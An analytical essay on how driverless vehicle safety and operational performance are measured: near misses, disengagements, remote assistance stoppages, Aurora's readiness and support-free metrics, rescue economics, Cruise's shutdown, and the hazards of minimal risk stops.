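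Leading measures are meant to reveal danger sooner. The simplest is hard braking, which a company can count whenever deceleration passes a set limit. Near misses are closer to actual crashes, and a common way to identify them is by time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second would hit it in two seconds if neither changed speed. A company might count every case where this time falls below 1.5 seconds as a near miss.

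Near misses are useful for measuring safety because they are common. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses per million miles and a bad update increases the rate by half. If near misses occur independently, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change within about 300,000 miles. It would need about 2.6 billion miles to have the same chance of detecting a 50 per cent increase in serious-injury crashes from Waymo's current rate.

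Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, safety performance indicators measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For example, a developer may claim that its cars detect pedestrians at least 40 metres away in all but one of every 10,000 encounters. If late detections become more frequent than that, the claim is false, even if every pedestrian crossed safely. Engineers can then look for the cause before anyone is hurt.

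Each of these measures is useful as evidence of safety only if it predicts harm. Hard braking is especially ambiguous. A car may brake hard because it detected a hazard late, because a child ran out without warning, or because it misidentified a plastic bag as a child. A car that fails to detect the child will not brake. If managers reward engineers for reducing hard braking, the easiest way to succeed may be to make the car respond to fewer hazards.

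To validate a leading measure, researchers could calculate it for past software releases and districts, model how it relates to the injury crash rate in some of them, and test the model's predictions on the rest. They would also need to repeat the test after engineers began trying to improve the measure, since it could then stop predicting crashes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes might be enough for a rough test, but its three serious-injury crashes are too few, so researchers predicting deaths would have to assume that the same relationship holds for the worst crashes.

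Simulation can provide some evidence about serious crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

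Leading measures, such as near-miss counts, can also miss dangerous events if they rely on the car's own perception. A car that never detects a cyclist will not record a near miss with that cyclist, however close it comes. A fleet with poor perception could therefore report fewer near misses than a fleet with good perception. To find the missed events, someone has to check samples of the raw sensor recordings with separate software or human reviewers, or use roadside cameras.

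## Measuring performance by completed trips and human rescues

Driverless vehicles rarely injure anyone seriously, but they stop and need help many times a day, so there is far more data on their performance than on their safety. It is hard to decide which interruptions count as failures, and a fleet can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### Disengagements

For years, companies testing in California had to report their disengagements. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition. A disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed, or when a test driver had to take over at once to keep the vehicle safe.

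A low disengagement count is not necessarily a good sign. In *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argued that too few disengagements suggest a company's vehicles aren't encountering situations they could learn from, while too many similar ones suggest the system isn't learning enough. He added that miles on an uncongested motorway are easy to accumulate. Disengagement rates, like crash rates, depend heavily on where the cars drive, so a company that tests in a city centre could record more disengagements than one that tests on motorways and still have better software.

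The instructions given to test drivers also affect the count. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, although waiting is riskier.

The reports also covered only vehicles with testing permits, so they excluded the million or more passenger trips that Waymo was making for the public in California each month by September 2025. And a driverless car that stopped in its lane, unable to work out how to proceed, might record no disengagement if its software was still running.

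California dropped the reports in April 2026. Companies now report immobilisations, system failures and, for test vehicles only, hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The company must also report what kind of object the vehicle perceived. That detail could help expose needless stops, but the rule excludes slower city streets, where taxis do much of their driving.

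### Remote assistance requests

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) records a dispute over which stops to report. Commission staff wanted a report whenever a vehicle reached a minimal risk condition. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise wanted to report only the vehicles that someone had to retrieve. San Francisco thought it could be useful to know about every call for remote assistance, even though many calls don't indicate a problem.

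The commission chose a measure in between, which it called a stoppage event. This occurs when a vehicle stops and cannot proceed without outside help, either remote or in person. Stops of at least 30 seconds count toward the fleet's totals, and those of at least two minutes also require an individual report.

Any such threshold can mislead. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 requests for help a day and remote staff resolve each one in 25 seconds, so the company records no stoppages. If staff shortages raise the time to 35 seconds, the company records 1,000 stoppages a day, although the cars are no worse. The clock also starts when the car first stops, even if that stop was routine. A car that waits 40 seconds at a red light and then needs 20 seconds of remote help counts as a 60-second stoppage, although it delays its passenger by only 20 seconds.

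A request for help doesn't always mean that the car was unable to cope. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) says that an expert sometimes has to review the stop to tell whether such help was necessary. That is a fair point about the software, but the car waits until someone answers, so the passenger loses time either way.

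The rate also depends on what the count is divided by. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance about 4 times for every 100 rides. But Hubbard reports that the cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. They can stop for help on those miles too. If the stops are spread evenly over all miles, passengers experience about 2 for every 100 rides.

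### Immobilisations and retrievals

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in the road and cannot resume by itself. California's new, narrower definition covers only vehicles in an active travel lane that someone has to retrieve or drive, either at the scene or remotely. It therefore excludes a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes until a remote assistant gives it permission to move, and a car that breaks down at the kerb, even though its passenger is also stranded.

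Driverless cars sometimes get stuck for reasons unrelated to how well they drive. In 2023, for example, activists disabled some by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

In a retrieval, someone drives the vehicle away or has it towed. The commission separately counts relaunches, in which staff travel to the vehicle but it then drives off by itself. A company that published only its retrievals would undercount how often its vehicles need on-site support.

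These counts can diverge widely, as they did during San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025. In early January, a Waymo representative declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on autonomously.

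In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency calculated that as many as 64 stops had ended in a retrieval. Its own search of city records for 2 p.m. to midnight found 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

| Measure | Count during the power cut | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Includes some stops that Waymo attributes to ordinary traffic |
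| Retrievals | Up to 64 | Includes cars parked out of the way, but omits long stops that ended without a retrieval |
| Immobilisations, by California's 2026 definition | Up to 64 | Omits any retrieved car that was not in a travel lane |
| Incidents in city records | 42 | Omits stops that nobody reported, and may treat several cars as one incident |

The highest count is about 38 times the lowest. The number of retrievals probably understates disruption, because a stationary taxi delays the drivers behind it whether a technician or a remote assistant eventually gets it moving. The figure of 1,593 stops probably overstates disruption, since some cars were waiting in queues that would have held up anyone. The length and location of each stop would resolve much of this uncertainty, but SFMTA complained that Waymo's confidentiality claims prevented the city from seeing them. City records also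 show first responders moving immobilised cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

### Aurora's separate measures of safety and performance

Before its first driverless launch, Aurora published one number for its progress on safety and another for its trucks' performance. The safety number, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, is the weighted completeness of the safety case for a route. According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, the company decides what evidence would satisfy each claim in the safety case, and teams gather it. Reviewers called Safety Case Leads assess the evidence, can ask for more, and close the claim when the evidence is good enough. The measure rises as they close claims, so a week of poor driving performance does not necessarily lower it.

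The Autonomy Performance Indicator measures how far the trucks can drive without on-site support. The formal definition appears in Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025). It is the percentage of all "commercially-representative miles" on the launch route in a quarter that fall into any of these groups:

- miles that needed no support from an operator in the truck or from anyone else on site
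- miles that the truck drove autonomously with remote input
- miles on which someone did give support, but Aurora's internal analysis, including simulation, found that the truck had not needed it.

Aurora's indicator counts remotely assisted miles as successes, so a truck that received remote assistance 50 times between Dallas and Houston could still score 100 per cent. Aurora designed it to penalise on-site support, which the company expects to be the most expensive kind. The score is therefore a better guide to how many technicians Aurora will need than to how many remote assistants.

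The rule about unnecessary support leaves more room for judgement. Suppose operators take over on 15 of 100 loads, and analysts decide that five of those takeovers were unnecessary. The share of loads counted as support-free then rises from 85 to 90 per cent. The rule is sensible, because a company should want its operators to take over whenever they are in doubt, and should not penalise the software each time. But outsiders cannot check the analysis, and a simulation may miss the same problems as the software it tests.

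The indicator reached 99 per cent at the end of 2023. Aurora then concentrated on a stricter figure, the share of loads that scored 100 per cent. This share can be much lower than the indicator, depending on how long each episode of support lasts. Suppose that 1 per cent of miles need support. If each episode lasts 10 miles, one occurs every 1,000 miles on average, and about 79 per cent of 240-mile loads need no support. If each lasts 2.4 miles, one occurs every 240 miles on average, and only about 37 per cent of loads need no support.

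Aurora's readiness measure rose from 97 per cent at the end of October 2024 to 99 per cent at the end of January 2025. But only 79 per cent of loads in the last quarter of 2024 were support-free, because a software fault disrupted the first two weeks. Excluding those weeks, the figure was 88 per cent. If Aurora ran the same number of loads each week, only about 30 per cent were support-free during the fault. By the reliability formula given earlier, failures would then have been roughly nine times as frequent as in the rest of the quarter.

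This episode does not prove that the trucks stayed safe while the fault lasted, since operators were aboard and could take over. But readers needed both the readiness measure and the 79 per cent figure to see that the trucks had performed badly while work on the safety case continued.

Performance then recovered in the first quarter of 2025. Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of loads running the software the company planned to launch were support-free, compared with a launch target of about 90 per cent. Across all software releases, the figure was 88 per cent, below the target. The 95 per cent figure is the right one for a launch decision, because customers' freight would travel with that software. It would be misleading only if Aurora had tried many releases and picked the best one after seeing the results.

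Reviewers closed the last software and vehicle claims in April, taking the readiness measure to 100 per cent, and regular driverless runs began on 27 April. Aurora had reviewed the safety case and commercial performance separately in its release process, which also covered business and legal questions. It required a complete safety case before launch, but described 90 per cent support-free loads as an estimate of where performance would be.

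Aurora never expected every load to be support-free, because someone will always have to come out to change a burst tyre. Human-driven trucks get burst tyres too, so a fair comparison would either leave these events out or count them for both kinds of truck.

### On-time arrival

A freight customer may not care who helped a truck as long as the load arrives on time. By early February 2025, Aurora had delivered more than 9,500 loads with an operator aboard, and it put their on-time rate at nearly 100 per cent. Yet about a fifth of the loads in the most recent quarter had needed support. Loads that need support can still arrive on time because an operator in the cab can take the wheel within seconds. With an empty cab, the same fault could delay the load by hours. Aurora calls its on-time figure an "Aurora controlled rate", which suggests it excludes delays the company attributes to others.

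The record without an operator is better evidence. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 100 per cent on-time performance over more than 100,000 driverless miles, which is about 400 runs between Dallas and Houston. If all 400 were on time, the 3/n rule puts the late rate at no more than about 0.7 per cent.

But loads that bad weather keeps off driverless trucks do not lower the on-time rate. According to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), bad weather constrained the company's driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. Aurora has since approved its software for driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind, which should improve availability even though the on-time rate cannot go any higher.

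Generous schedules can also hide failures. At 60 miles an hour, a 240-mile run takes four hours. If the customer allows six, a truck could stop on the hard shoulder for nearly two hours and still arrive on time.

### Why longer routes are harder

A support-free rate applies to trips of a particular length. If 90 per cent of 240-mile trips need no on-site support and failures strike evenly along the road, the mean distance between failures is

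m = −240 / ln 0.9 ≈ 2,280 miles.

At that rate, the probability of completing 1,000 miles without support is

exp(−1,000 / 2,280) ≈ 64 per cent.

The example is realistic because Aurora extended a supervised pilot with the carrier Werner in April 2025 to a route of more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Routes this long are especially attractive for driverless trucks because the law limits human drivers' working hours.

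| Route | Approximate length | Support-free trips if the Dallas–Houston rate is 90% | Support-free trips if it is 95% | Miles between failures needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Houston | 240 miles | 90% | 95% | 23,900 |
| Fort Worth to El Paso | 600 miles | 77% | 88% | 59,700 |
| Fort Worth to Phoenix | 1,000 miles | 64% | 81% | 99,500 |

A truck that only just met Aurora's launch target would have to become about 44 times as reliable to complete 99 per cent of the Phoenix trips.

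This calculation is weak because it assumes that failures are spread evenly along a trip. If they all happened on the streets around the depots, a 1,000-mile trip would succeed as often as a 240-mile one, and the rate would stay at 90 per cent. If motorway miles were no harder on the new route than on the old one, the true rate would be between 64 and 90 per cent. Aurora could narrow the range by publishing how many failures happen at each end of a trip and how many in between.

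### How quickly the numbers become reliable

If stoppages are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on their rate is about

1.96 / √N,

where N is the number of stoppages. A hundred stoppages therefore give the rate to within about 20 per cent. At one every 2,280 miles, Aurora's trucks would reach a hundred in 228,000 miles. The 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate equally precisely are nearly 40,000 times as far.

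At the same failure rate, Aurora's trucks would have needed on-site support about 190 times in the 440,000 miles that Paxton reports, which is enough to measure the rate to within 14 per cent. But the same miles could not show that the trucks crashed less often than an average American vehicle. Waymo's California fleet provides evidence much faster, averaging a hundred remote assistance stops in less than an hour and a half.

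A company can also spot a bad software release quickly. If 88 per cent of loads are normally support-free, the chance that three or fewer out of ten will be is less than one in 10,000. During Aurora's fault in October 2024, only about three in ten loads were support-free, so a few days of freight could have revealed that something was wrong.

The margin of error is larger when stoppages come in clusters, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. If they always came in groups of four, a hundred stoppages would amount to only 25 independent events, and the margin would double to about 40 per cent.

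Each new condition also needs its own evidence. We can learn little from a hundred stoppages on dry roads about how often a truck will need help in the rain. If a fleet drives a tenth of its miles in rain, and stoppages are no more common in those miles, it would have to drive almost 2.3 million miles in total to collect a hundred stoppages in the rain.

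## The argument that a safe system can fail commercially

A driverless fleet could run for years without injuring anyone and still lose money on every mile. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Customers pay for trips that reach the destination at a predictable time.
2. When a vehicle cannot finish a trip, the operator has to pay people to help it.
3. A vehicle costs money even when it stands idle.
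4. Competition from human drivers limits what the operator can charge.

It follows that below some level of performance, revenue cannot cover costs, however few people the vehicles hurt.

People who make this argument often leave out the fourth premise, but without it an unreliable operator could raise its prices. The limit on prices is fairly clear in trucking. Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) cites an American Transportation Research Institute estimate that drivers' labour costs about $1 a mile. A freight carrier has little reason to pay much more than that for a computer driver, unless the computer lets each truck haul more freight.

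The argument has no premise about injuries. Crashes affect a company's finances through insurance, lawsuits and the loss of permits, but a company with no crashes could still fall below the threshold. The argument is valid, so the useful question is where the threshold lies.

### Margin per mile

A simple formula for the margin on each mile is

M = P − V − K × r − F / N.

P is the price per mile, and V is the running cost per mile, including remote assistance. K is the average cost of a rescue (a call-out for on-site support), and r is the number of rescues per mile. F is the vehicle's fixed cost per year, and N is the number of miles it drives per year. For now, we assume that a customer pays for every mile.

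Aurora now mostly sells a full transport service, in which it runs the trucks and carries the insurance. From 2027 it plans to move customers to a subscription, under which they buy and operate the trucks and pay Aurora for the driving. In Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief financial officer, David Maday, puts the full service at more than $2 a mile and the subscription target at "$0.85 plus".

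Aurora does not give a cost per rescue, so suppose each one costs $1,500, which might cover two technicians and a vehicle for half a day, plus the disruption to the load. The table shows how much of an 85-cent subscription would be left after rescues if failures were spread evenly along the 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston.

| Loads that need no rescue | Miles between rescues | Rescue cost per mile | Left from 85 cents |
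|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 500 | $2.99 | −$2.14 |
| 79% | 1,020 | $1.47 | −$0.62 |
| 90% | 2,280 | $0.66 | $0.19 |
| 95% | 4,680 | $0.32 | $0.53 |
| 98.8% | 20,000 | $0.08 | $0.77 |

At 90 per cent, roughly Aurora's launch target, rescues would cost more than three quarters of the subscription price. The remaining 19 cents would have to cover sensors, computers, remote staff and everything else. *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*, a summary of a 2025 investor talk, gave the subscription price as 65 to 85 cents. At 65 cents, a rescue every 2,280 miles would use up the whole price.

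The savings from greater reliability shrink quickly. Increasing the distance between rescues from 2,280 to 20,000 miles saves 58 cents a mile, but increasing it to 60,000 saves only another 5 cents. Aurora's *Investor Presentation* (2026) plots the expected cost of on-site support for distances up to 60,000 miles, which suggests that the company is planning for rescues to become this rare. At that point, other costs would matter far more than the cost of rescues.

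The break-even point depends on those other costs. If running and fixed costs take 45 of the 85 cents, the company has 40 cents a mile to spend on rescues and needs to average at least 3,750 miles between them. About 94 per cent of Dallas–Houston loads would then have to finish without a rescue. A company at 90 per cent would lose money on each mile, while one at 95 per cent would make a small profit.

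These figures depend on the assumed $1,500 per rescue. If a rescue cost $500, one every 2,280 miles would cost 22 cents a mile, and if it cost $3,000, the same rate would cost $1.32. The formula also assumes the company pays only for the rescues it needs, when in practice it has to keep technicians on call. Keeping a crew ready around the clock at $100 an hour would cost $876,000 a year. Spread over ten trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year, that is 44 cents a mile even if nothing breaks. With 100 trucks on the same route, it would be about 4 cents, so a small fleet may lose money on rescues mainly because of its size.

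Under the formula, a company can also increase its margin by making its trucks less cautious. If this halved the number of rescues, the company would save 33 cents a mile in the 2,280-mile case. Any extra crashes would reduce the margin only if they were frequent enough to raise insurance premiums or legal costs.

### What remote assistance costs

Remote assistance is much cheaper than a rescue, provided that each person can look after many vehicles. If a specialist costs w dollars an hour and covers n vehicles that average s miles an hour, the cost per mile is

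w / (n × s).

Suppose the specialist costs $50 an hour and the trucks average 50 miles an hour. With one specialist per truck, remote assistance costs $1 a mile, as much as the human driver the system was meant to replace. With 20 trucks per specialist it costs 5 cents a mile, and with 100, 1 cent. Aurora plans to go from one specialist for a few trucks to one for many between 2025 and 2027. When an analyst asked in July 2026 about the cost of both kinds of support, chief executive Chris Urmson said the trends were positive but gave no numbers.

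Taxis cost more per mile to supervise than trucks because they cover less ground in an hour. A specialist who looks after 20 taxis averaging 10 miles an hour costs 25 cents a mile. But a city taxi also earns more per mile than a truck.

### Aurora's clean record and idle trucks

Aurora's first year of driverless freight illustrates the gap between safety and performance. Aurora attributed no collisions to its system in 2025, though that record was too short to prove much. Bad weather still constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 per cent of the time that year.

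"Constrained" may cover delays and restrictions as well as complete stops, so the trucks may have lost less than 40 per cent of their working time. Still, their customers are paying for long hours. Hirschbach's chief executive says he expects "consistent 24/7 service" from the trucks. Detmar Logistics, which hauls sand for oil and gas drilling, wants them to run for more than 20 hours a day on a 60-mile route. If a truck can't leave because of rain, the carrier has to find a human driver or deliver late. With a good forecast, the carrier can book the driver a day ahead, which it can't do for a breakdown.

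A worked example in Aurora's investor presentation shows how much a truck's profit depends on keeping it busy. On the 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, both human-driven and Aurora trucks bring in $2.05 a mile. A truck with one human driver makes three trips and a profit of $185 a week. An Aurora truck makes eight trips and a profit of $1,695, because it covers more miles and each mile costs $1.84 instead of $1.99.

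If $1,600 of the Aurora truck's weekly cost is fixed, its running cost is $1.64 a mile, and each mile contributes 41 cents towards the fixed cost and profit. If bad weather cancels 40 per cent of the trips, the truck drives 4,800 miles instead of 8,000 and loses about $1,300 of that contribution. Its weekly profit falls by more than three quarters, to less than $400, even though it has not crashed or broken down.

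Aurora's real trucks have not yet reached the mileage in the example. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the trucks it runs for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week, or at least 225,000 a year. That would be excellent for a human driver, since US law limits human drivers to 11 hours of driving at a time. But with the same assumed fixed cost, the truck in the example would earn about $160 at about 4,300 miles a week, slightly less than the one with a human driver, because most of the promised profit comes from the second 4,000 miles.

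Aurora removed several of these limits in 2026. After approving driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind, it prepared a software release to handle more severe rain and the full range of complex construction sites on its motorway routes. It was also adding the ability to change routes mid-trip, so that a truck could continue when a road was closed. In July it launched second-generation hardware, with better sensor cleaning and a design life of one million miles, on trucks that run with nobody behind the wheel. Aurora expects this hardware to cost half as much as the first generation. Light snow was still outside the operational design domain in July, but Urmson hoped to add it towards the end of the year.

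These changes should increase N, the number of miles over which the company can spread its fixed costs. To estimate the increase, customers would need a 2026 figure comparable to the 40 per cent, preferably one that separates cancelled trips from delayed ones.

### What Aurora earns and spends

Aurora is still losing a lot of money. In 2025, it had $3 million in revenue and used $581 million in cash on operations. In the first quarter of 2026, it had a net loss of $223 million on revenue of $1 million. In the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $266 million on revenue of $2 million, and CFi.CN reports a net loss of $270 million.

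These losses mostly reflect the cost of developing the technology, so they do not prove that unreliable trucks are unprofitable. Research and development cost $164 million in the second quarter, excluding stock-based pay. Aurora had about 25 trucks in July, and a fleet that size could not cover that expense even if every truck ran perfectly. The direct cost of providing the service is more relevant, and Aurora spent $7 million on it to earn the $2 million. But some of those loads had human operators aboard, so this gap does not measure the cost of failed driverless trips either.

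Aurora expects revenue of $14 million to $16 million in 2026. It aims to have 200 trucks by the end of the year and expects them to earn at a rate of about $80 million a year by then. That is $400,000 per truck, or 200,000 miles at $2 a mile, so the trucks would already have to be busy for most of the week to meet the forecast. FleetOwner reported in October that Aurora expected its revenue in 2027 to be 150 per cent higher than in late 2026. If that means 150 per cent more than the $80 million rate, revenue in 2027 would be about $200 million.

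Aurora would need a far larger fleet to cover the cost of research. A truck that drives 200,000 miles a year would bring in $170,000 under the 85-cent-a-mile subscription. If half of that remained after direct costs, Aurora would need about 9,500 trucks to pay for research and administration, which now cost roughly $800 million a year. If rescues and remote staff cost another 20 cents a mile, each truck would contribute $45,000 instead of $85,000, and the company would need nearly 18,000 trucks.

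Aurora wants its direct costs to match its revenue by the end of 2026. Its presentation lists six ways to get there: more routes, busier trucks, a more valuable service, fewer remote staff per truck, less on-site support and cheaper hardware. Most of these depend on better performance, and none is a lower crash rate. But safety does reduce costs. Maday said Aurora pays "really good rates" for insurance because of its record, while acknowledging that the record was still limited.

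### What ended Cruise

Cruise, the driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, is the industry's best-known commercial failure, and it had to pay for a great deal of human help. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that its cars had a remote assistance session every four or five miles and spent 2 to 4 per cent of their time in one. It said it had about one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

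Those two staffing figures are compatible. Filling one post around the clock takes four or five full-time people, so Cruise would have needed only 0.2 to 0.3 remote assistants per car. The rest of the 1.5 workers per car must have had other jobs, such as cleaning, charging, repairing and retrieving the cars. If each worker cost $75,000 a year and each car drove 40,000 miles a year, the whole operations staff would have cost about $2.80 a mile. At the $50 an hour and 10 miles an hour assumed earlier, the remote assistants on duty would have accounted for only 25 to 33 cents of that.

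Even those assistants could not have been busy all the time. If 200 cars each spend 3 per cent of their time in a session, an average of six need help at once. But if requests arrive at random, six assistants would be too few about 39 per cent of the time. Ten would be too few about 4 per cent of the time, and 13 less than half of 1 per cent of the time. Cruise's ratio of one assistant to every 15 to 20 cars works out at 10 to 13 assistants for 200 cars, so the company was paying for a sensible margin of idle time. No such margin would be enough if a power cut stopped half the fleet.

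Cruise's much higher remote assistance rate is not directly comparable with Waymo's rate of one stop per 200 miles in California in 2026. Waymo's figure covers only stops, while Cruise's included sessions that a car requested before it had determined that it needed help, and some of those cars never stopped.

A safety failure took Cruise's cars off the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service everywhere.

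The suspension reduced the formula's paid miles to zero while most of the fixed costs continued. A fleet also has no availability if it is not safe enough to keep its permits.

General Motors kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash, and Cruise resumed driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel. On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the taxi programme. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that running a taxi fleet was expensive and was not the company's core business. General Motors had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year.

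A safety failure ended Cruise's driverless service, and General Motors later ended the programme because of the expected cost of building a profitable business. The two causes are hard to separate, because Cruise lost more than a year of driverless operation to the suspension while Waymo expanded. General Motors had accepted heavy losses before the crash, including about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, and without the crash it might well have continued for longer. But a fleet that needed fewer people would have been cheaper to relaunch, and General Motors would have had a stronger reason to wait.

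Cruise is therefore a poor example of a safe system that failed commercially, since regulators had found it unsafe. It does support the narrower claim that operating costs can decide whether a fleet's owner keeps funding it. It also shows that the owner's willingness to keep funding the fleet may depend on both safety and robust performance, since a serious crash makes investors reconsider costs they had been prepared to accept.

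### Waymo's growth despite its stoppages

Waymo's cars often stop for help, but most of those stops are cheap, so the company's rapid growth need not contradict the argument. Suppose each stop takes two minutes of a remote assistant's time at $50 an hour, and assistants are idle for two thirds of their shifts. Each stop would then cost $5, or 2.5 cents a mile at one stop per 200 miles.

On-site support would cost more. If 4 per cent of ordinary remote assistance stops ended in a retrieval, roughly the upper limit during San Francisco's power cut, Waymo would need one retrieval every 5,000 miles. At $300 each, which assumes a technician based in the same city, retrievals would add 6 cents a mile. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so the total of 8.5 cents a mile would be about 16 cents for each mile with a passenger aboard. Waymo can afford that, because city taxi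 fares usually run to several dollars a mile.

The commercial threshold thus depends on how often vehicles fail, what each failure costs, and what customers pay. A truck that stops once every 2,280 miles on a rural motorway could be less profitable than a taxi that stops every 200 miles in a city, if the truck needs a technician each time and the taxi needs only a mouse click.

Passengers have also been forgiving so far. Waymo's California ridership reached a record in September 2026 despite the earlier loss of freeway service. A passenger will probably use the service again after the car hesitates for a minute, but may not after missing a flight. Growth in total ridership can hide the loss of passengers who leave while the company keeps opening new areas.

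Waymo's growth also does not prove that it makes a profit. Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately, and Waymo has raised billions of dollars from investors. Its growth is good evidence that people want driverless rides despite the stoppages, but Waymo could still be losing money on each ride.

### How long investors can wait

That leads to a second reply, that investors can cover the losses until engineers fix the problem. Aurora's history partly supports this. Its *2024 Analyst & Investor Day* (2024) showed that the share of supervised loads needing no support rose from 32 per cent at the beginning of 2023 to a little over 60 per cent by the end. If the cabs had been empty at the beginning of that year and each failure had cost $1,500, rescues would have cost about $7 a mile. Investors kept funding the company, and the trucks reached the launch target about a year after the presentation.

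However, the timetable has slipped. In 2024, Aurora expected to launch at the end of that year and to make a gross profit in 2026. It launched in April 2025, and it now aims to break even, excluding research and overheads, at the end of 2026. In both the 2024 and 2026 presentations, Aurora counts on cheaper remote assistance, less on-site support and new hardware.

Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and expected to use $190 million to $220 million a quarter for the rest of the year. At that rate, the money would last until about the end of 2027. The company said in February that it had enough to reach positive cash flow in 2028, which would require it to use less cash each quarter. It can also sell shares, as it did in the second quarter to raise $215 million, although part of that went to staff bonuses and related taxes. Further sales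 depend on investors believing that the trucks will eventually be profitable.

An unreliable fleet is cheap to support while it is small. If Aurora lost 50 cents on every mile, 25 trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would lose $2.5 million a year, which is small compared with its research budget. But 10,000 trucks would lose $1 billion a year. Investors can cover these losses during a trial, but a company that expands before fixing the unreliability needs more money from them with every truck it adds.

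## When a stopped or confused vehicle is itself a hazard

Investors can cover a driverless company's own losses, but they do not compensate the drivers stuck behind a stalled taxi or the patient whose ambulance cannot get past it. These harms to other people raise the most serious objection to separating safety from robust performance. A factory machine is usually harmless when it stops because it stands in a place built for it, but a car that stops halfway through a trip may be a heavy obstacle in moving traffic. If failing to perform always endangers someone, the "safe but unreliable" taxi described earlier cannot exist.

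The objection is strongest on fast roads. Suppose a driver sees a stopped car 80 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A driver going 30 miles an hour stops in about 35 metres, but one going 65 hits the stopped car at about 45 miles an hour.

The objection is weakest when a taxi abandons its trip at the kerb, because the taxi is then no more dangerous than any other parked car. The objection also doesn't address the opposite mistake, in which a car keeps driving where it should have stopped. That mistake caused Waymo's most serious trouble with regulators in 2026.

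### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

A driverless vehicle that cannot continue tries to reach a minimal risk condition, but definitions differ on how safe that condition must be. SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Another definition, quoted by Brettin and colleagues, describes the vehicle as stopping "in a safe condition" and treats "minimal risk condition" and "safe condition" as equivalent. Brettin and colleagues distinguish the two because the least risky stop available may still be riskier than society accepts.

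They add that a vehicle that brakes without assessing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its radio link on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe.

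Most research covers events only up to the point when the vehicle stops, but Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, ask what should happen next. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after either its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. An ISO standard is stricter and requires a human to take part every time. These rules help prevent a car from setting off too soon, but they also keep it in the road for longer. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for a vehicle whose fault persists.

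The remote operator then has three options: leave the vehicle where it is, send it back into traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place. If the car has stopped in a motorway traffic lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it, but moving it could make things worse. The radio link could fail halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers who expected it to stay still could misjudge its movements. A hard shoulder is usually the least dangerous place to stop on a motorway, but the risk there may still be too high, and rejoining fast traffic from a standstill is also dangerous. On city streets the choice is easier, because traffic is slower and drivers are used to stationary cars.

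Suppose a car stopped in a motorway lane causes an injury crash once in every ten hours of standing there, and a technician needs an hour to arrive. Waiting for the technician then carries about a 10 per cent chance of an injury crash. If limping to the shoulder carries a 4 per cent chance, the operator should move the car, though few people would call 4 per cent acceptable. Kröger and Brettin warn that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options.

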